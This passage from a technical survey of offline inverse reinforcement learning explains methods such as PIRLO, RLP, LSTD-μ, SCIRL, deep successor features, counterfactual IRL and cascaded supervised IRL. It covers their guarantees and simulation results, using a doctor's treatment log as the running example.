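Both sets are infinite, so in practice the analyst proposes one reward at a time and the algorithm checks whether it belongs. The check computes the highest and lowest Q-values possible under the allowed dynamics. For an untried treatment, the highest value comes from assuming that it leads to the best possible next condition, and the lowest from assuming the worst. The running time grows only as $HS^2A$, for $S$ conditions and $A$ treatments.

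PIRLO, the pessimistic version, also allows for sampling error. It replaces $\hat p$ with a confidence set containing every $p'$ that satisfies

$$\|p'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\ \le\ \sqrt{2\hat\beta/N_h(s,a)}$$

on the logged combinations, where $\hat\beta$ grows with the number of conditions and only logarithmically with the count. It also excludes dynamics under which the doctor's treatments lead to conditions absent from the data. A reward enters the subset if the lowest value of the doctor's treatment is at least the highest value of every alternative. It enters the superset if the highest value of her treatment is at least the lowest value of every alternative.

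These tests let the two sides of a comparison use different dynamics, which can't happen in reality. Lazzati and colleagues accept this because the exact test requires solving a bilinear program, which is hard in general. This simplification can only shrink the subset and enlarge the superset, so the guarantee still holds.

Suppose trainees gave B to 200 patients and 100 recovered fully. IRLO sets $q=0.5$ and, for $g=1$, certifies every reward with $c\ge0.5$. If the true $q$ is 0.55, the certificates for rewards with $0.5\le c<0.55$ are wrong. With a 5% error probability, PIRLO's confidence set contains values of $q$ from roughly one third to two thirds. PIRLO certifies rewards with $c$ above this range, rejects those with $c$ below it and leaves the rest undecided.

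Lazzati and colleagues call this property inclusion monotonicity. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated subset lies inside the true feasible set and the estimated superset contains the true feasible set. An empty subset and a superset containing every reward would satisfy this trivially, so the property is useful only alongside an accuracy guarantee.

### How much data the guarantees need

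The number of patient histories needed from the doctor is at most

$$\tau^E\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_E}}\right),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the probability of the rarest condition that her patients reach at any decision. The desired accuracy $\epsilon$ does not appear, because these records only have to show each condition once. With 100 such conditions and a small error probability, about 900 histories are enough if the rarest occurs in 1% of them. If it occurs in 0.1%, the number is about 9,000.

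For the auxiliary data, IRLO needs at most

$$\tau^b\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3Z\ln\frac1\delta}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\tfrac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}}\right)$$

histories. Here $Z$ counts the logged combinations of condition, treatment and decision, $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of conditions seen at any one decision, and $\rho_b$ is the probability of the rarest logged combination. Halving the error takes four times as much data. PIRLO's bound has an extra term,

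$$\frac{H^6\ln\frac1\delta}{\rho_{bE}\,\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\tfrac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big),$$

where $\rho_{bE}$ is the lowest probability with which the auxiliary policy reaches one of the doctor's conditions and makes her choice there. Lazzati and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so a better analysis or algorithm might reduce the sixth power.

The accuracy $\epsilon$ is the distance from the estimated sets to $\mathcal R^\cap$ and $\mathcal R^\cup$, not to the true feasible set. In the original example, only trying B can settle the costs between 0 and 1, however many more patients are treated with A. Even where coverage is complete, the confidence sets can be very wide. With 100 conditions, 5 treatments and 10 decisions, PIRLO's formula gives a radius of about 0.84 after 1,000 uses of a treatment in one condition at one decision. With that radius, 42% of those patients could move to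 different conditions from the ones the estimate predicts under the true dynamics.

### The trivial reward

The guaranteed subset always contains the reward that assigns 0 to the doctor's treatment and −1 to any other. Following the doctor gives a total of 0, which no policy can beat under any dynamics, so this reward explains the log perfectly even without auxiliary records. But, like the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ built from a behaviour clone, it only encodes what the doctor did. If a new drug made one of her old choices obsolete, the reward would still penalize any departure from that choice.

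When the log contains only the doctor's own decisions, every reward in the guaranteed subset shares part of this defect. Lazzati and colleagues prove that each of them satisfies

$$r_h(s,\pi_h^E(s))\ \ge\ r_h(s,a)$$

for every treatment $a$ in every condition she reaches. None can represent a doctor who accepts an immediate cost for a later benefit. Suppose she always prescribes an unpleasant course of chemotherapy that cures the patient, and the reward is −0.5 for the chemotherapy and +1 for the cure. If nobody has ever tried waiting, waiting might cure the patient just as well, and then her choice would be a mistake under this reward. The analyst can't certify it, although it may be exactly what she cares about. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this brings IRL closer to behaviour cloning.

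Auxiliary data can remove the restriction and so widen the range of motives an analyst can confidently attribute to the doctor. If the log records an alternative's outcomes, and they differ from those of the doctor's treatment, then some guaranteed reward function gives the alternative a higher immediate reward and still makes her choice optimal. Records of untreated patients who stayed ill, for example, would let the analyst certify the chemotherapy reward.

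### Checking rewards against highway drivers

PIRLO sorts proposed rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided, so an analyst can use it to check the output of another IRL method. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on records of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. They reduced 25 features, including speeds and positions, to 80 discrete states. They treated each driver in turn as the expert and used the pooled trajectories of all ten as auxiliary data.

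They designed three rewards by hand and ran PIRLO's check on each. The first, a plausible one, penalized changing lanes, having a car in front and having an occupied lane to the right. PIRLO put it in the superset for six of the ten drivers and in the subset for none, so it was undecided for those six and rejected for the other four. The second was the same reward with its sign reversed, and it failed for all ten. The third, a cloning reward that gives positive values to the driver's own actions, passed both tests for all ten.

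The check caught an absurd reward, but the only reward it certified was uninformative. The four rejections are hard to interpret. Those drivers may have had other goals, but the coarse states also made them look more random than they were, which violates the assumption that the expert is deterministic. Lazzati and colleagues also removed some auxiliary records that conflicted with the expert data, and report that the cloning reward would otherwise have failed the subset test.

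### Pessimism about each reward entry

PIRLO uses pessimism to decide which rewards to certify. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, apply it to the reward values themselves. They start from the fact that every feasible reward of the older kind has the form

$$r_h(s,a)=-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{a\text{ is not an expert action}\}+V_h(s)-\mathbb E_{s'}[V_{h+1}(s')].$$

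The analyst chooses a value function $V$, which serves as the potential in potential shaping, and non-negative amounts $A$ by which other treatments fall short of the doctor's. The RLP algorithm estimates the doctor's actions and the transition probabilities by counting, then puts these estimates into the reward formula. It also subtracts a count-based penalty $b_h(s,a)$, which is proportional to $H$ for an untried treatment.

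With high probability, the resulting reward $\hat r$ is nowhere higher than the feasible reward $r$ with the same $V$ and $A$. This makes $\hat r$ safe to optimize in a specific sense. Let $\hat\pi$ be within $\epsilon'$ of the best policy under $\hat r$, and suppose that $\hat r$ misjudges the value of the doctor's policy by at most $\epsilon$. Writing $J^\pi(r)$ for a policy's return and $J^*(r)$ for the best possible,

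$$J^*(r)-J^{\hat\pi}(r)\ \le\ J^*(r)-J^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\ \le\ J^*(r)-J^{\pi^E}(\hat r)+\epsilon'\ \le\ \epsilon+\epsilon'.$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat r\le r$, the second because $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as the doctor under $\hat r$, and the third because the doctor is optimal under $r$. So $\hat r$ needs to be accurate only along the doctor's path. Elsewhere it is enough that $\hat r$ is not too high.

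The argument accounts for gaps in the data but not for ambiguity in the reward. It compares $\hat r$ with the feasible reward that shares its $V$ and $A$, but the log does not determine which $V$ and $A$ are the doctor's. The penalty also makes the reward misleading as an explanation, because a treatment that hospitals rarely logged will look like one the doctor disliked.

To bound $\epsilon$, Zhao and colleagues require the log to cover the policy $\pi$ on which they evaluate the reward:

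$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)}\le C^\star,$$

where $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of conditions and treatments at decision $h$. This is an average of the ratios whose maximum defined $C^\pi$ earlier, but it is still infinite if $\pi$ does anything the log lacks. For small $\epsilon$, the required number of histories is of order $H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$, where $\log\mathcal N$ measures the variety of value functions under consideration and is at worst roughly $S$. Their lower bound is of order $H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$. Apart from factors of $H$ and logarithms, the two match when there are at least as many treatments as conditions. With 100 conditions and 5 treatments, a factor of 20 remains unexplained.

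Lazzati and colleagues object that this approach works only when the logging policy is close enough to the expert's, and that it then makes the expert only approximately optimal. Even the trivial reward makes her exactly optimal, whatever the log contains. Their own assumption that the auxiliary policy sometimes makes each of the doctor's choices weakens the coverage objection, because it also makes $C^\star$ finite for her policy, though possibly large. The methods differ more in their output. RLP returns rewards that are ready to optimize and discourage untried treatments, while PIRLO reports that the question can't be settled from the log.

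### From membership to degree of fit

A feasible set treats a near miss like a complete failure. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with someone who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Both are infeasible, though the 0.99 is clearly closer to the truth. They replace membership with a score, the amount that the expert gives up under the proposed reward:

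$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r).$$

Lower is better, and feasible rewards score 0. The two muffin rewards score 0.01 and 1.

The change matters most when there are many states. Suppose there is a single decision, and the analyst knows that treatment A is worth the same amount $\theta$, between −1 and 1, in every condition, while B is worth 0. If a doctor always picks A, her policy is optimal for any $\theta\ge0$. If she picks B in just one condition, her policy is optimal only for $\theta=0$, where the two treatments tie. An analyst who wants the exact feasible set must therefore check every condition. The score changes very little, since with 1,000 equally likely conditions, $\theta=1$ scores 0.001. When the learner can explore, Lazzati and colleagues use the score to obtain guarantees for linear models that don't depend on the number of states. Their offline guarantee covers only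 finite tables of states and actions.

Offline, untried treatments cause the same trouble as before. In the three-state example with $c=0$ and $g=1$, the score equals $q$, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define a best and a worst score over all dynamics that agree with the log:

$$\bar{\mathcal C}^{b}(r)=\min_{p'}\bar{\mathcal C}_{p'}(r),\qquad \bar{\mathcal C}^{w}(r)=\max_{p'}\bar{\mathcal C}_{p'}(r).$$

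A worst score of 0 means that the reward is in $\mathcal R^\cap$, and a best score of 0 means that it is in $\mathcal R^\cup$. Their algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates the scores to accuracy $\epsilon$, and the number of auxiliary histories it needs is of order

$$\frac{H^4\log\frac1\delta}{\epsilon^2d_{\min}}\Big(S+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest logged combination. An analyst who will tolerate a score up to $\Delta$ can then choose which error to avoid. Accepting only estimates below $\Delta-\epsilon$ keeps out rewards that fit too badly, and accepting everything up to $\Delta+\epsilon$ avoids losing any that fit well enough.

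The score depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the bad muffin reward by 100 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01, the same as the good one's, and the zero reward gets a perfect score of 0. A version for imperfect experts partly addresses this. The analyst specifies in advance that the doctor falls short of the optimum by between $L$ and $U$, and the score measures how far outside that range her shortfall is under a given reward. If $L$ is positive, the zero reward no longer gets a perfect score. The data requirement stays the same, but the analyst has to get $L$ and $U$ from a source other than the log.

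A reward with a good score can also be unsafe to optimize. The reward that scores 0.01 is highest for the cake. If the person actually values the muffin at 1 and the cake at 0, a policy trained on that reward chooses the cake and gets a value of 0 when it could have gotten 1.

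## Simulation studies of off-policy feature estimation

The guarantees in the previous section cover finite tables of conditions and treatments. By 2011, researchers were working on batch methods for larger problems that describe each decision with a list of features and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$. The main difficulty is then estimating a policy's feature expectations from decisions made under a different policy.

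### Why each candidate policy needs an estimate

Starting from a given condition and treatment, the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow }\pi\Big],$$

and $\mu^\pi$ without arguments is their average over patients at admission. If the features are stability and drug use, $\mu^\pi$ holds the discounted number of decisions at which the patient is stable and the discounted number at which she gets the drug. Because the reward is linear, $Q^\pi(s,a)=w^\top\mu^\pi(s,a)$, and the policy's expected return is $w^\top\mu^\pi$.

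Max-margin IRL, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, searches for reward weights under which the doctor's policy scores higher than every other policy tried so far.

1. Average the discounted features over the log to get the doctor's $\mu^E$.
2. Estimate $\mu^{\pi_j}$ for the current candidate policy $\pi_j$.
3. Find the smallest weights $w$ with $w^\top\mu^E\ge w^\top\mu^{\pi_j}+1$ for all candidates so far.
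4. Compute the best policy under $w^\top\phi$, make it the next candidate and return to step 2.

The loop stops when a candidate policy's feature expectations come close to the doctor's. For any weights, including her unknown true ones, the two policies' returns then differ by at most $\|w\|\,\|\mu^\pi-\mu^E\|$. This bound is a guarantee about imitation, and Klein, in his 2013 doctoral thesis on IRL, describes the Abbeel–Ng algorithm as intrinsically an imitation method because it outputs a mixture of policies. An analyst who wants a reward has to take the weights from the iteration that came closest.

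Step 2 normally relies on rollouts. With only a log, the analyst has to predict what would have happened under a policy that nobody followed. This is called off-policy evaluation.

### LSTD-μ

Feature expectations obey a Bellman equation,

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P,\ a'\sim\pi}[\mu^\pi(s',a')],$$

so each component is an ordinary Q-function with one feature in place of the reward. Any algorithm that estimates Q-functions from logged transitions can therefore estimate $\mu^\pi$ by carrying a vector instead of a number.

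Suppose that the drug always stabilizes an unstable patient and that stable patients stay stable. Let $\phi=(1\text{ if stable},\,1\text{ if given the drug})$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The doctor treats unstable patients and leaves stable ones alone, while the candidate policy also treats a quarter of stable patients. Take a logged transition in which an unstable patient got the drug and became stable. If the current estimates for a stable patient are $(10,\,3.25)$ when treated and $(10,\,2.25)$ when not, the target for the update is

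$$(0,1)+0.9\,\big[0.25\,(10,\,3.25)+0.75\,(10,\,2.25)\big]=(9,\,3.25).$$

With a step size of 0.1, an algorithm would update its current estimate from $(5,2)$ to $(5.4,\,2.125)$. The patient's next condition came from the log, and the next treatment from the candidate policy.

Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, brought this idea to IRL with a method called LSTD-μ, which solves for the end point of such updates directly. It approximates $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ by $\Xi^\top\psi(s,a)$, where $\psi$ is a vector of basis functions that the analyst chooses. Written as sums over logged transitions, as Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, write them, the equations for a candidate $\pi$ are

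$$A=\sum_i\psi(s_i,a_i)\Big(\psi(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_i')\,\psi(s_i',a')\Big)^{\!\top},\qquad Z=\sum_i\psi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

and $\Xi=A^{-1}Z$. Only $A$ changes with the candidate, and one matrix inversion serves all the features. The method needs neither a simulator nor a dynamics model.

### When a candidate leaves the data

The doctor's log contains no stable patient who got the drug. If $\psi$ has a separate entry for each pair of condition and treatment, the row of $A$ for that pair is all zeros, so $A$ has no inverse. A common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $A$. This gives an answer, but it sets the estimate for the missing pair to $(0,0)$, as though a stable patient's history ended when she got the drug.

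The error then spreads through the Bellman equation. For a stable patient who goes untreated, the estimate falls from $(10,\,2.25)$ to about $(3.1,\,0)$. If every patient arrives unstable, the estimate for the candidate policy as a whole falls from $(9,\,3.25)$ to about $(2.1,\,1)$, while the doctor's feature expectations are $(9,1)$. The two policies actually differ only in drug use, so a reward that explains the doctor should penalize the drug. But the estimates imply that both policies use the same amount of the drug and that the doctor keeps patients stable far longer, so the next reward would put all its weight on stability and none on avoiding unnecessary treatment.

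The wrong estimates satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every logged transition, so testing them on a held-out portion of the doctor's records would not reveal the errors. A smoother basis avoids the row of zeros but fills the gap by extrapolation, which can't be checked against the log either. The doctor's own estimated feature counts can also be unreliable when demonstrations are few. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) showed that the quality of the learned policy is highly sensitive to errors in these counts.

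### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided evaluating one candidate after another. Their method works with whole trajectories $\tau$, such as complete hospital stays. Among all distributions over trajectories whose feature counts match the expert's to within a tolerance $\epsilon_i$, it picks the one closest in relative entropy to the distribution under a baseline policy. The solution reweights the baseline distribution $Q$:

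$$P(\tau\mid w)\ \propto\ Q(\tau)\,\exp(w^\top f^\tau),$$

where $f^\tau$ is the discounted sum of features along the trajectory. Evaluating $Q$ requires the transition probabilities. They cancel, however, if the analyst has sample trajectories from some policy $\pi$ in the same environment, because each trajectory's transition probabilities are the same under both policies. The gradient for weight $w_i$ becomes

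$$\hat f_i-\sum_\tau\omega_\tau f_i^\tau-\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,\epsilon_i,\qquad \omega_\tau\ \propto\ \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp(w^\top f^\tau),$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the expert's average, and $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under the baseline and sampling policies. The importance weights $\omega_\tau$ sum to 1.

Suppose the two policies are the same and three sampled trajectories score 0, 1 and 3 under the current reward. Their importance weights are about 4%, 11% and 84%. As the reward grows, the estimate depends on fewer trajectories, and it can never represent behaviour missing from the sample. The exponential weighting also favours trajectories that succeeded by chance. If a treatment works 80% of the time and success adds 1 to the score, its success rate in the reweighted data is 92%, although no policy could achieve that.

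Boularias and colleagues gave each IRL method 10 expert demonstrations in a 50 × 50 gridworld where moves succeeded 70% of the time. With 10 additional trajectories of random actions, relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one. Maximum-entropy IRL with a learned dynamics model missed the large reward at the goal because the model was inaccurate, and its policy earned about zero per step. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods came close to the expert's performance, but the model-based one was given the states that could follow each action and only had to learn the success rate. A nearest-neighbour copy of the expert's actions also became optimal there after 100 demonstrations.

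These tests show that the reward can be learned from few demonstrations, but they used more than a fixed expert log. The random trajectories were collected from the environment and covered actions the expert would avoid. Boularias and colleagues also used the exact transition probabilities to find the best policy for each learned reward, which isolates the quality of the reward but removes the risk of planning from incomplete data. In a hospital, trainees' records could replace the random trajectories, but the analyst would have to estimate how likely the trainees were to choose each treatment. Underestimating that probability by 10% at each of 20 decisions would inflate a stay's importance weight about eightfold.

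### SCIRL: evaluating only the expert

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) then introduced SCIRL, which drops the candidate policies and estimates feature expectations only for the expert's policy. Since $w^\top\mu^E(s,a)$ is the value of giving treatment $a$ in condition $s$ and following the doctor afterwards, the doctor's choice should have the highest value in every logged condition. SCIRL therefore trains a classifier to predict the doctor's treatment, using $w^\top\hat\mu^E(s,a)$ as the score of each option, and takes the classifier's weights as the reward weights.

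Klein and colleagues proved a bound on how far the doctor falls short of optimal under the learned reward, averaged over the conditions she visits:

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*(s)-V^{\pi_E}(s)\big]\ \le\ \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar\epsilon_Q+\epsilon_c\,\frac{2\gamma\,\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the classifier's error rate and $\bar\epsilon_Q$ reflects errors in the estimated values of all treatments, including those the doctor didn't give. $C_f$ compares the states that arbitrary policies can reach with the doctor's distribution $\rho_E$, and it is infinite if she never visits some reachable state. In the best case, with $C_f=1$, $\bar\epsilon_Q=0$, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1 in size, a 1% classification error gives a bound of 1.8, while the largest possible return is 10. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, but it would give the classifier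 no basis for choosing between treatments, so a low error rate rules it out.

An expert-only log gives little information about $\mu^E(s,a)$ for treatments she avoided. Klein and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that any other action merely delays the expert's action by one step, so that $\hat\mu^E(s,a)=\gamma\hat\mu^E(s,a_i)$ whenever $a\ne a_i$. They acknowledged that this heuristic falls outside the proof. It also changes what the classifier learns. With the margin loss they used, the loss on record $i$ simplifies to

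$$\max\big\{0,\ 1-(1-\gamma)\,w^\top\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)\big\}.$$

The features describe only the state, so the loss depends on which states follow and not on which action was chosen. On a long record, a reward of 1 in every state gives zero loss, and that reward makes every policy optimal. The penalty on the size of $w$ steers the method away from this solution. With one feature per state, the method gives no reward to states outside the log and zero or positive reward to states in it. This resembles the pessimism that later methods impose deliberately.

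The heuristic worked well on a simulated three-lane highway whose true reward favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. Klein and colleagues divided the states into 729 cells, trained SCIRL on 9 to 400 expert transitions, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They scored the optimal policy for each learned reward by its value under the true reward, starting from uniformly random states. After about 100 transitions, SCIRL performed close to the expert and matched the Abbeel–Ng algorithm, which used an exact model of the traffic. A plain classifier trained on 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten.

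That is good evidence that a reward can generalize better than a copied policy when the true dynamics are available for planning. The plain classifier did not use the dynamics. The demonstrations also began in random states, so they covered more of the highway than a record of routine driving would.

In a related shortcut, Tossou and Dimitrakakis estimated the expert's Q-function from the least-squares equations, using the expert's logged next actions instead of a candidate policy's, and put the estimate into the soft-optimal policy formula. The weights can then be found by concave maximization, without repeated planning. The Q-values of treatments missing from the log still depend entirely on how the basis functions generalize.

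### Deep successor feature networks

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, went back to max-margin IRL and replaced the linear approximation in LSTD-μ with a neural network. Their deep successor feature network (DSFN) takes a state and action and outputs a vector $\mu_\theta(s,a)$. For each logged transition, the training target is

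$$y=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}[\mu_\theta(s',a')],$$

or just $\phi(s,a)$ if the episode ends. Training minimizes the squared distance between $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and $y$, and stops when the loss on held-out expert transitions is low enough. As the stable patients showed, a low loss there doesn't rule out large errors on untried actions.

Lee and colleagues therefore start the loop near the expert. They first train an imitator to predict both the expert's action and the next state. Its policy becomes the first candidate, and its hidden layers supply the features $\phi$. Each round of the loop runs DSFN, computes the max-margin weights and runs a standard deep Q-learning algorithm. The loop usually converges in fewer than five rounds, but when the first candidate was very different from the expert, the errors spread and the loop failed to converge. (The paper prints the margin constraint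 with its sign reversed, so $w=0$ would satisfy it.)

In the hospital example, the errors are smaller when the initial candidate policy is close to the doctor's. If the candidate treats 1% of stable patients instead of 25%, the error in its estimated stability falls from 6.9 to 0.8. But the true difference in drug use between the candidate and the doctor is then only 0.09, so the error still dominates the next reward update.

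The simulated tests used three small control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley; in Cartpole, a moving cart balances a pole; and in Acrobot, a two-link arm swings itself upward. The tasks have two to six state dimensions and two or three actions. Lee and colleagues trained an expert online, recorded 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes from it, and then stopped using the simulator for training. They compared DSFN with LSTD-μ and SCIRL, the only IRL baselines they knew of that were designed for this setting. All three methods received the same initial policy and features. They averaged the results over five trials.

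DSFN outperformed both baselines on every task at every data size, and came close to expert performance with about a tenth of the data. Lee and colleagues attributed LSTD-μ's poor results to its dependence on coverage, which left its equations underdetermined. They found that SCIRL inherited this problem and was also hard to tune.

The comparison with the imitator is a better test of whether inferring a reward helps. LSTD-μ and SCIRL performed worse than the imitator that supplied their starting policy, so the IRL stage lost information that supervised learning had extracted. DSFN matched or outperformed the imitator. Lee and colleagues argue that this is an achievement because DSFN's final policy comes from optimizing a reward, which is harder than copying.

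Matching the imitator's performance is still weak evidence that DSFN recovered the expert's reward. The true rewards for these tasks are known, but the tests compared only policies, and only in the environments that produced the demonstrations. Any shaped version of the true reward could have done equally well there. A stronger test would have been to change the dynamics, for example by altering the car's engine, and check whether the learned reward still led to a good policy when the imitator's policy no longer performed well.

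### Counterfactual IRL

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, traced DSFN's need for a near-expert start to its reliance on logged actions. Their method, counterfactual IRL (CIRL), adds a model that predicts the patient's next measurements under any treatment, given her full history $h$. The predictions also serve as the features, so the reward is

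$$r(h,a)=w^\top\,\mathbb E\big[Y_{t+1}[a]\mid h\big],$$

where $Y_{t+1}[a]$ is the outcome that would follow treatment $a$. If the outcomes are tumour volume and side effects, the two weights show how the doctor trades one against the other. DSFN's features come from a network's hidden layers and have no such reading.

To evaluate a candidate policy, CIRL takes a history from the log, chooses any treatment and predicts the history that would result. It then moves its estimate toward the same kind of target that DSFN uses, but with the predicted history in place of a logged next state.

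In the earlier example, this would fill in the missing entry for treated stable patients, and the loop could start from any policy. The prediction's accuracy would then limit the accuracy of the result.

Bica and colleagues need three assumptions to justify the predictions: each recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment given, the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and every treatment has some chance of being given, whatever the patient's history. The last assumption excludes treatments the doctor never gives, which is the case that caused the trouble. Ordinary regression can also mislead, because a treatment may look harmful if doctors treat the sickest patients most. CIRL uses a network designed to correct for this bias.

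The method also tracks the average predicted outcome rather than the range of possible outcomes. If an operation leaves half of patients in good health and half in bad health, the model predicts fair health for each patient. When later treatment decisions or rewards depend on whether the operation worked, the estimated feature expectations can be wrong even if the predicted average is correct.

In the main simulation, treatment shrank a tumour and increased side effects, and the effects depended on the previous five time steps. The simulated doctor put a weight of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. CIRL was given 10,000 of the doctor's trajectories and, over 10 runs, recovered these weights more accurately than the alternatives that used ordinary predictive models. One alternative that used the patient's history found the right trade-off but varied much more between runs, and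 one that used only current measurements failed to find it.

Bica and colleagues then ran the learned policies in the simulator. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average return was −2.72 for the doctor, −2.89 for CIRL, −3.23 for the history-based alternative and −3.56 for DSFN. CIRL also had the best return of the learned policies in the five other combinations of weights and discount factor, though sometimes by a small margin. When the doctor weighted both outcomes equally, the average return was −2.81 for the doctor, −3.41 for CIRL and −3.60 for a version of DSFN with access to histories.

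The recovered weights give more direct evidence about the reward than the control tasks did. However, the simulated doctor's reward was a weighted sum of exactly the outcomes that CIRL uses as features. A doctor who cared about cost, or who tolerated side effects up to a threshold, would not fit that form. Bica and colleagues also didn't compare CIRL with plain behaviour cloning, so the simulation can't show whether the inferred reward improved on copying the doctor's actions. They and Lee's group later applied their methods to intensive-care records, which have no true weights to check the estimates against.

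### What later methods changed

Some researchers concluded that estimating feature expectations was unnecessary. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) kept SCIRL's idea of using the MDP's structure in a classifier but no longer required hand-picked features. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) criticized offline versions of older algorithms for relying heavily on off-policy evaluation or an estimated model, and proposed learning the policy without either.

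Methods that still compare the expert with a candidate policy have changed how they treat untried actions. LSTD-μ and DSFN use whatever value the fitted function gives them. Conservative methods such as CLARE, by Yue and colleagues, assign low reward to such actions so that a lack of data is less likely to make an action look good.

Later methods also replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks that can represent almost any reward. Researchers no longer had to know in advance what the doctor cares about, but they lost a restriction that had helped identify the true reward. With a few fixed features, a shaped reward is a possible alternative to the true one only if the shaping term is also a weighted sum of those features, whereas a flexible network can represent nearly every shaped reward.

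## Classification and regression methods, with their proofs and simulations

SCIRL turned a classifier into an IRL method, but it needed an estimate of the expert's feature expectations to build the classifier's score. A year later, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) removed that step in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. They train an ordinary classifier on the expert's actions, treat its score as a Q-function and solve the Bellman equation for the reward. Later methods do the same with action probabilities instead of scores. Setting the level of the scores in each state is the hard part, because the expert's choices show only how the scores differ between actions.

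### Cascaded supervised IRL

A classifier with score function $q$ predicts the treatment that scores highest in each condition. An optimal policy is related to its Q-function in the same way, so there is a reward under which $q$ is the optimal Q-function:

$$R^C(s,a)=q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}q(s',a')\Big].$$

The method estimates this reward in three steps.

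1. Train the classifier on the expert's states and actions.
2. For each logged transition, compute $\hat r_i=q(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s_i',a')$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $\hat r_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$. It averages over the next states, so the analyst needs no dynamics model.

Suppose the classifier gives treating and waiting scores of 2 and 1 for an unstable patient, and 1 and 4 for a stable one. With $\gamma=0.9$, the estimated reward for treating an unstable patient is $\hat r=2-0.9\times4=-1.6$ if the patient becomes stable and $2-0.9\times2=0.2$ if not. If treatment works 80% of the time, the regression returns the average, −1.24. Waiting leaves the patient unstable, so its reward is $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$. Treatment therefore has a lower immediate reward than waiting, but is worthwhile because of the recovery that follows.

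That interpretation depends on the score of 4. If both scores for stable patients were 2 lower, the classifier would predict the same treatments. But treating an unstable patient would now get a reward of 0.2, against −0.8 for waiting, so treatment would look good in itself. Shifting all the scores in a state by the same amount is equivalent to potential shaping, and training a classifier does not favour the right shift.

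The regression also needs auxiliary data, because the doctor's log has no unstable patients who went untreated. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, warns that a regression on expert data alone could give the missing treatments a higher reward than the doctor's. For each logged condition, he therefore adds an artificial record of every treatment the doctor did not choose, with a reward 1 below the lowest $\hat r_i$ in the log. In the original example, waiting with an unstable patient then gets −2.6 instead of −0.8. The immediate reward for treatment changes from 0.44 below that for waiting to 1.36 above it, so the reward no longer represents treatment as a cost accepted for a later benefit. Lazzati and colleagues proved that an expert-only log cannot show that the doctor accepts such a trade-off, and here the artificial records exclude it from the training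 data.

With auxiliary data, the method has a guarantee. Averaged over the conditions the doctor visits, her shortfall under the inferred reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_C\,\Delta q+\epsilon_R\,(1+C)\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the classifier's error rate, $\Delta q$ is the largest gap between the best and worst scores in any state, and $\epsilon_R$ is the regression error. $C$ compares the states reached by the best policy for the inferred reward with those the doctor visits. With a 1% error rate, a score gap of 3, a regression error of 0.05 and $C=1$, the bound is 1.3.

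$\epsilon_R$ is defined as the worst case over all treatment choices in the conditions the doctor reaches, so the auxiliary data must cover treatments she avoided. $C$ is infinite if the new policy reaches conditions that she never reaches. The guarantee does not cover the version with artificial records, which is the version Klein tested.

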